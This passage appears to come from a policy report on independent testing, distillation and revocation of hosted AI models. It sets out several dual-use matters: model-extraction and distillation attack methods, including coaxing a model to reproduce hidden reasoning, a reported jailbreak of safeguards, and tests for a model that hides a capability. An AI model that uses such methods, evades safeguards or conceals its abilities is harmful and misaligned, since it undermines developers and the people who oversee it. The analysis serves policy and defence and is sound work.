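Outside testers have had little time as well as limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that in a few days testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the testers end up assessing a version that nobody will use.

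Some testers have been able to do more than query a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI also assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Giving such an assurance takes the developer almost no effort and reveals no secrets, but METR could not check it without seeing the internal results.

University researchers mostly receive help with costs. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten academic access programmes as of September 2026, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six gave credits for AI services or computing, and two gave user accounts. Credits let a team send more requests, which helps it study rare behaviours, but credits alone do not reveal a model's probabilities or activations. Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last.

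An award of access does not guarantee that research can begin. Lavinda, a chemist, received a 25-seat workspace and, as university policy required, asked the IT department to approve its use by supervised students. The request received an automated ticket, but 18 days later nobody had made a decision. One case is not enough to establish how common such delays are, but a developer that counts seats awarded would record this award as a success.

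Older versions of hosted models are becoming harder to study. OpenAI removed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from its API in October 2026 and will remove the original GPT-5 on 11 December. On Bedrock, AWS warns that customers may lose access to a legacy model if they don't use it for 15 days, which could happen to a research team over a summer break. Outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after it is removed, but they can keep a downloaded model indefinitely.

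### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test safeguards have to send requests that look like misuse. A provider's automated systems may suspend their accounts, and the provider may have grounds to sue if the requests break its terms. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting what they find and leaving other users' data alone. Solaiman and colleagues count safe harbour evaluations among the main proposals for independent scrutiny of closed models. The promise protects testers only from the company that makes it, and it does not deepen their access to the model.

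Developers and the testers they invite can agree terms in a contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend engagement letters, agreed rules for the tests and non-disclosure agreements. Non-disclosure agreements mainly protect the developer, and a broad one could weaken outside scrutiny by preventing testers from publishing an unwelcome result. The terms of academic programmes are often vaguer. Lavinda compared two separate AI-assisted readings of these terms and found that five or seven of the ten programmes, depending on the reading, did not say who was liable for how people used the access. A professor who adds a student to a workspace may therefore not know who would be liable for the student's mistake.

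### Testing for a hidden capability

Suppose a university team suspects that a model is better at finding software flaws than its test results suggest. The team asks the model 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and it gets 100 right, the number expected from guessing. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not show it. The team cannot find out which through plain queries, however many it makes.

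The team should first ask the developer for documentation. If the developer filtered material about software flaws out of the training data, a low score is unsurprising. If hidden instructions tell the model to avoid the subject, the score is weak evidence of the model's ability. Testing a version without refusals or filters would then show whether the safeguards caused the low score.

Output probabilities allow a sharper test because they show the model's second choice. If the model had no relevant knowledge, the right answer would be its second choice in about 100 of the 300 questions it got wrong. If it was the second choice in 240, the model would almost certainly contain more knowledge than its answers showed. Partial knowledge would not explain this well, because it should also have raised the number of right first choices.

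The team could then fine-tune the model on 100 similar questions with correct answers and test it on new ones. A rise in accuracy from 25% to 80% would suggest that the model already had the ability, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. To check this, the team could give an older version the same training. If it improved as much, the examples might have taught both models how to handle the test. The team would need to examine activations only if these results conflicted.

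Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and this combination resembles the middle one, which they consider suitable for models with significant jumps in capability. An ordinary fine-tuning service would not be enough, because its safety tests might block the tuned model for doing what the team wanted to measure. The developer would have to grant an exception.

The exception carries risks. The tuned model might help an intruder, and a team member could misuse it or lose a password. The probabilities could reveal details of the model's design, and enough saved answers could help someone train a copy. The developer's staff would also have to spend time supervising the work.

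An isolated project on the developer's servers would serve both the researchers and the developer reasonably well. Named researchers would use temporary accounts that log every action, and the developer would delete the tuned model at the end. If the researchers needed activations, they would send a tool for the developer to inspect and run. A contract would guarantee them at least 20 working days of access and protect them from bans for the agreed tests. It would also let them publish their conclusions after the developer had removed details that would help an attacker. An outside referee would settle disputes about what to remove. The researchers could save time by first trying their methods on an open-weight model.

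The team would still have to trust that the developer had given it the model that customers would use. After release, the team could repeat some of the original questions on the public version, although different safeguards might explain a different score. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, might eventually provide better proof because they could run the tests without exposing the model or the team's questions. Charnock and colleagues expect that these tools must first handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate.

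## Copying a model through its outputs

A hosted model computes every answer from its weights, so every answer is evidence about what the weights contain. A single answer reveals very little, since most models would name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but a customer who collects thousands can learn much more about how one particular model behaves. The developer can't withhold those answers without closing the service. Premise 4, that the developer can protect the service from copying and bypass, therefore depends partly on how much a customer can rebuild from answers alone.

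Suppose a model writes "therefore" 70% of the time and "so" 30% of the time at one point in a sentence. A customer who repeats the request 1,000 times can estimate the 70% figure to within about three percentage points. Another model, usually called the student, can learn these probabilities by training on the replies. For each word, the training software typically gives the student a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the student had assigned to the word the original model chose. If the student gives "therefore" a probability of 50%, its average penalty is 0.69. At 90% the penalty is 0.76, and at 70% it is 0.61, the lowest possible value. Reducing the penalty moves the student's probabilities towards the original model's, even though no reply states them.

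### Theft, extraction and distillation

An intruder who steals the weights gets the model itself and can run it without the developer's classifiers or logs. Preventing this theft is a matter of computer security. The size of the file helps a little, because a long transfer gives a developer that watches outgoing traffic a chance to notice. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which would take about 62 hours to send at 100 megabits per second.

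Exact extraction means calculating some or all of a model's weights from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this to small commercial models in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Some of these models added up weighted inputs and converted the sum to a probability. For example, a lender's model with two inputs, income and debt, might calculate a probability *p* using the formula ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × income + *b* × debt + *c*. A customer can recover the whole model with three well-chosen queries, because each gives an equation and there are only three unknown numbers. If the model returns 27% when both inputs are zero, *c* is about −1. If it then returns 50% when income is one and debt is zero, *a* is about 1, and if it returns 12% when income is zero and debt is one, *b* is about −1.

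Language models have far too many weights for this, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. In Babbage, the larger of the two, the list had 2,048 numbers, so the tens of thousands of scores could vary in only 2,048 independent ways. The researchers collected enough scores to count those ways, which told them the length of the list, and then worked out the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for both models and did not reveal their other layers. OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features the attack relied on.

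Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. The student model can differ from the original in size and design, and will have different weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an openly published case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing the result of one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it repeatedly.

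### Anthropic's account of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell accounts. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

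MiniMax carried out over 13 million of the exchanges, which focused on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot carried out over 3.4 million exchanges. It also targeted programming and tool use, along with data analysis and image recognition, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

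DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges but used them in more varied ways. In some, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it, which produced step-by-step training examples. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and it could use the grades as scores for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with what it called high confidence. It compared internet addresses, examined the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases checked its findings with other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the request data to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing with the company's published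 product plans. These kinds of evidence are independent of each other, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

### What a campaign costs

Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. A programmer who works with an AI agent could send that many requests in a few days, so a per-account limit low enough to slow the campaign much would also stop ordinary work. Some accounts were used far more than the average, however. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and even if it had 900, they would have averaged about 3,800 exchanges each.

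*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a later campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. It involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. If Anthropic had capped every account at 20 a day, the operators could have kept the same pace by opening about 7,000 more accounts.

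Price is not much of a barrier either. The table is based on assumed prices of $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it writes. A short exchange has 1,000 tokens in each direction and costs 1.8 cents. A long one, more typical of programming, has 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out and costs 9 cents. The last row uses Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba, as reported in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

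| Company | Exchanges | Cost if short | Cost if long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $2,700 | $13,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $61,000 | $306,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $234,000 | $1.2 million |
| Alibaba | 151 million | $2.7 million | $13.6 million |

Real costs could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the length of the exchanges. Sharing subscriptions would reduce them, and paying with stolen cards would shift them to someone else. Even the largest figure is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model from scratch. But the distiller must also pay for a capable student model, the computing power to train it and staff to choose the examples.

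### The September advisory

In September, Anthropic described five distillation campaigns involving almost 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek. The methods had also become harder to spot. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen API keys, transcripts bought from resellers, and customers' requests that companies silently passed to Claude. Someone who asked a Chinese chatbot for help might therefore have received Claude's answer and unknowingly supplied a realistic question for the chatbot's next round of training.

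On 8 September the US government made its own accusation in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

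The advisory's lists are weak evidence of what went into any particular model, though this does not refute its main accusation. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot did not need to evade any controls to use it. The advisory also counts MiniMax's use of Claude Code to write its own software, which is not distillation.

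The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest point. At 9 cents an exchange, though, DeepSeek would have needed about 62 million exchanges to spend another $5.6 million, and in February Anthropic attributed 150,000 to it. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other developers, but it probably saved more because American companies had already paid for the models that wrote the answers.

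China rejected the accusations the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no specific commitments.

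The two governments are partly talking about different things. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to false accounts, breaches of its terms, and use from a country where it does not offer the service.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

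The quantities partly support the second view. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 32 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. That is too little distilled text to replace the main stage of training, but it can matter a great deal in the later stages, when a few thousand well-chosen examples may teach a model to plan a programming task or check its own work.

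The agencies say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 less than six weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5, so it could have used that data only in the last weeks of Kimi K3's training.

A fair test would be to train the same student model twice, once with answers from the American models and once without, and compare the results. Only the Chinese developers could run this test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

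US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers who rely on distillation "can never get ahead of us". This is plausible if the student model only imitates, since it has no better example to learn from. It is less convincing if the student is trained by reinforcement learning, with Claude grading its answers. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so the student could eventually write better answers than Claude. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is concerned about speed instead. It argues that distilling each generation of American models lets Chinese developers lock in its gains, just as AI may begin to accelerate AI research.

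### Countermeasures and their costs to honest users

Account checks make each new account harder to open. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers used these routes most often. Students and small companies now have more to prove. The checks also have to work quickly, since distillers can replace banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security.

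Traffic analysis looks for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are unusual. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits.

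Honest customers do all of these things. A hospital choosing between two models would score hundreds of replies, and a shop might generate thousands of imaginary complaints to test its complaint-sorting software. A start-up whose app becomes popular overnight would jump straight to its maximum usage. This kind of analysis also works best with stored logs, which some customers refuse to allow. The agencies want model developers and cloud companies to compare what they see, because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each. That would involve more companies in monitoring ordinary users.

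Developers can also hide a model's reasoning or show users only a summary of it. Leading models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is useful for training a copy because it contains the method as well as the result. But without the full text, a student can't see where a proof went wrong, and an outside tester loses evidence about why the model behaved as it did.

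Hiding a model's reasoning does not always prevent copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who began trying to extract hidden reasoning in early July. They manipulated their conversations with the model until it reproduced the protected text, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. DeepSeek had earlier asked Claude to invent the reasoning behind a finished answer, a method that did not require the original text.

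Classifiers can block requests meant to draw out a model's reasoning. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for distillation, but a mathematics teacher who wants a hundred fully worked solutions may send very similar requests. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

The agencies recommend the harsher step of subtly altering replies to suspected distillers so that the models trained on them learn less. A wrongly suspected customer would not know that the replies had been altered, which was also the drawback of the invisible safeguards that Anthropic abandoned on Fable 5. The method may also fail against its intended targets, because the advisory says that distillers run quality checks to detect such defences. A large company can test samples of its data, but a nurse asking about a dose would probably trust the altered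 reply.

Watermarks can help a developer prove that someone trained a model on its model's outputs, but they don't prevent it. In one common design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model slightly favour one half. Ordinary text would take about 500 of every 1,000 words from the favoured halves. A text with 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which is too many to be chance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. Translating or rewriting the answers before training would probably weaken that trace. Watermarking also makes the wording slightly worse for honest users, because the software sometimes steers the model away from the word it would have chosen.

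Anthropic's contract terms, like OpenAI's, restrict the use of its outputs to train competing models. These terms bind customers who accept them, but a company that buys transcripts from someone else may never have agreed to them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct querying. Account checks and rate limits cannot stop a company from training on conversations that a legitimate user has already saved and sold. The law adds little protection, because distillation is not illegal in itself and US export controls did not cover it as of June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

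### Safeguards and dangerous skills in the copy

Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House memo of April 2026 also said distillation can remove them. Neither Anthropic's February account nor the agencies' advisory reports any measurement of whether safeguards survive distillation.

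The warning is sound for classifiers, because a student trained on a model's answers does not acquire the software around that model. The student can learn refusals like any other behaviour, but the distiller chooses the examples. Programming questions produce few refusals, and the distiller can find and delete most of those with a simple search. The distiller can also add restrictions. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

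A student model can also acquire traits that its developer didn't intend. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. This happened when both models came from the same original model, but generally not when they came from different ones. A Chinese student model built separately from Claude would therefore be unlikely to pick up Claude's caution from its answers to ordinary programming questions.

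Some dangerous skills are easier to copy through a model's outputs than others. If a classifier blocks questions about making a virus more infectious, the distiller gets no answers on that subject to train the student model on, although the student may have learned some virology elsewhere. Hacking skills are harder to block because they overlap with ordinary programming. A student that learns from Claude how to trace a fault through a large program also gets better at finding flaws to exploit, even if no single exchange looks like an attack.

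American developers could measure both effects without China's help. They already distil their own models, so they could train an open-weight model on as many programming answers as a typical campaign collects, then compare its refusals and hacking ability with those of a copy without this training.

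## Withdrawing access after release

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers in 2020 partly because it could never take back a model it had published. The host of a model can revoke, or withdraw after release, one user's account, one capability, access for one customer or country, or the whole model.

### From one account to a whole model

Closing an account affects the fewest people. When Anthropic banned a criminal who had used Claude Code for extortion in 2025, nobody else's service changed. But a banned user may return under another name.

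Withdrawing a capability affects everyone who wanted it. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked one way of getting the model to find software flaws. A developer can also reverse such a restriction, as Anthropic did in September when it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has also withdrawn a model from a single customer. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the US government approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut it off soon after the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White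 House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this customer, while a source close to the company says Anthropic acted without any such threat.

Developers routinely withdraw old versions of their models on dates they announce in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in one evening.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

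The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or take the models off the market. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, while its other models kept running.

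Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the reported technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The company says other public models could find the same flaws, and objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed named US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5, but he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

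Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and address them. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new classifier.

### The legal basis and the undisclosed reasons

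Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied these powers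 to foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of allied countries.

The order's legality depends heavily on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the bill as a sign that existing controls had not traditionally covered remote access.

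Commerce could reply that access transfers technology because users can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the code a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the models.

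Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, challenged the order in court on 23 June. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

The government said much less about the danger itself. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. S&P Global reports that Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Kessler, when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, said another part of Commerce did such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that part of Commerce tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and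 after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials may have had other motives. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions the risk that China could distil the model. The National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated.

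The jailbreak explanation fits the way the controls ended fairly well, since the government lifted them after Anthropic blocked the technique. But the government also let selected organisations use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, before it let the public use Fable 5. It was evidently concerned about who had access as well as the flaw.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic complied within five hours, but it could not cut off foreigners while continuing to serve Americans. A customer's payment details and internet address may suggest where they live, but not their citizenship. Anthropic usually knows even less about people who use apps built on Claude. The company had good reason not to guess, because a mistake could bring criminal penalties.

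The exemption of 26 June avoided this problem because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees. Anthropic had chosen Mythos customers individually, so it could restore them one at a time, just as it had removed the telecommunications company. Selective withdrawal depends on what a developer already knows about its users. Anthropic could prepare for another such order by checking every user's passport, but then hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

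The ban on foreign employees may also have made the flaw harder to fix. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to solve the problem.

Developers usually present revocation as a way to respond to misuse. But in June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which it wanted to keep selling, because the government could compel it to. A court or a new owner could also force a withdrawal, with or without good reason. Some members of Congress want to make the government's power explicit, and two of them introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

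### The cost of depending on a hosted model

Legion LegalTech builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. It is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm from the suspension "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The suspension also interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of the models.

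Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the British government lobbied for an exemption, but that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment.

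Some of these accounts probably overstate how much customers depended on the models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals could have built much around it, and customers could still use Opus 4.8. Legion also had a legal reason to describe its losses as severe.

Losing a model after a year of use would be much harder. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required the US military to stop using its models. About three months later the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), so up to a third may still have depended on them even though the department had strong reason to move quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that businesses may also have trouble finding everything that uses a model, since internal tools and AI agents can send it requests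 automatically.

The developer loses money and trust too. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share offering prospectus that the government could take similar action again, which could seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome. A developer that found a serious flaw in its own model would face many of the same losses, so it might wait for more evidence before withdrawing the model. The June case doesn't show how strong the temptation to wait is, because Anthropic also had technical reasons to consider the flaw minor.

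An agreed standard for judging jailbreaks could make such decisions easier. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures in the most severe cases as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal does not set a score at which a developer should take its model offline.

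Limiting access at launch disrupts customers less than withdrawing a model later, because they do not yet depend on it. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Customers can also prepare for a withdrawal. Two researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that the UK run frontier AI locally, negotiate access guarantees with other governments, and list the loss of access as a national risk. Local copies and guarantees would reduce the disruption from a sudden withdrawal, but would also make it harder to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

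### What withdrawal cannot undo

Users keep the answers they got before access was withdrawn. If someone used Fable 5 on 10 June to find a flaw in a hospital's booking system, they still knew about the flaw after the model went offline. They also kept any hacking skills they had learned from it.

A distilled copy also keeps working after access to the original model is withdrawn. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day between April and June. At that rate, a distiller could have collected about 1.9 million exchanges in Fable 5's first three days. Withdrawing access is more useful against harm that requires continued access, such as a long intrusion in which the model carries out each step.

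A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up even this limited power. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June and Amazon had then found the same flaw, neither a corrected version nor Lutnick's letter could have switched off the copies people had already downloaded. Legion's Canadian developers and the British hospitals could also have kept working throughout the dispute if they had hardware powerful enough to run the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

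## Cloud resellers, operators and downstream apps as weak links

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 from foreigners, but the company could not tell which of its users were foreign, partly because many used apps that other companies had built on Claude. Other controls on use run into the same difficulty, because a developer can vet its customers carefully and still know almost nothing about its customers' customers. A thief or an unauthorised reseller can also get in at any point between the developer and the end user. Premise 4, which covers bypass as well as copying, therefore depends partly on companies the developer does not run.

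### What each company in the chain knows

Suppose a software company sells an appointment system to 600 dental practices, and the system includes an assistant built on a hosted model. A receptionist at one practice starts asking the assistant how to alter prescriptions for strong painkillers. The practice knows the receptionist by name. The software company knows which login the questions came from, but probably nobody there reads them. The cloud company hosting the model sees the software company's account. The model's developer may see nothing, or it may see a single key used for 100,000 requests a day, ten of them about prescriptions.

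Suppose a software company builds an app on a developer's model and serves 600 practices through a single API key. A receptionist at one practice asks the app ten questions that appear to be misuse. The practice manager could deal with the receptionist in an afternoon, but doesn't have the developer's classifiers or staff who recognise misuse. If the developer notices the questions, it can revoke the key, which cuts off all 600 practices, or write to the software company and wait for an answer.

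A user banned from one app can also move to another app built on the same model, where the operator has no reason to be suspicious. OpenAI recommends codes for identifying end users, but these may not link the two accounts because each operator creates its own.

Ansari cites a proposal that companies renting out computing power should help enforce AI rules by keeping records and checking who their customers are. This suits model training, where a few large customers book long jobs. It is harder to apply to model use, because requests arrive in enormous numbers and software generates many of them. Ansari also cites a criticism that the European Union's AI Act gives duties to developers of general-purpose models but leaves responsibility for downstream harm largely unresolved.

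### What the platforms require

A customer's obligations depend on the model as well as the platform. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts to most of its own models if a classifier flags the activity as suspicious, and authorised staff may then read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. These customers are probably larger than average, and some will have thousands of their own end users, so the exemption may remove the logs where Google knows least about who is sending the prompts.

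Google is stricter with other companies' strongest models. It logs every prompt and response for the Claude Fable and Mythos models and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Both Google and the developer run automated checks on the logs. Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. Some developers can exempt a project by approving it for zero data retention.

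| Model and platform | What the provider may keep | For how long | Where the logs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts linked to suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google Cloud |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | The customer's own environment |
| Claude Fable and Mythos on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google Cloud, with sharing to Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
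| Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS |
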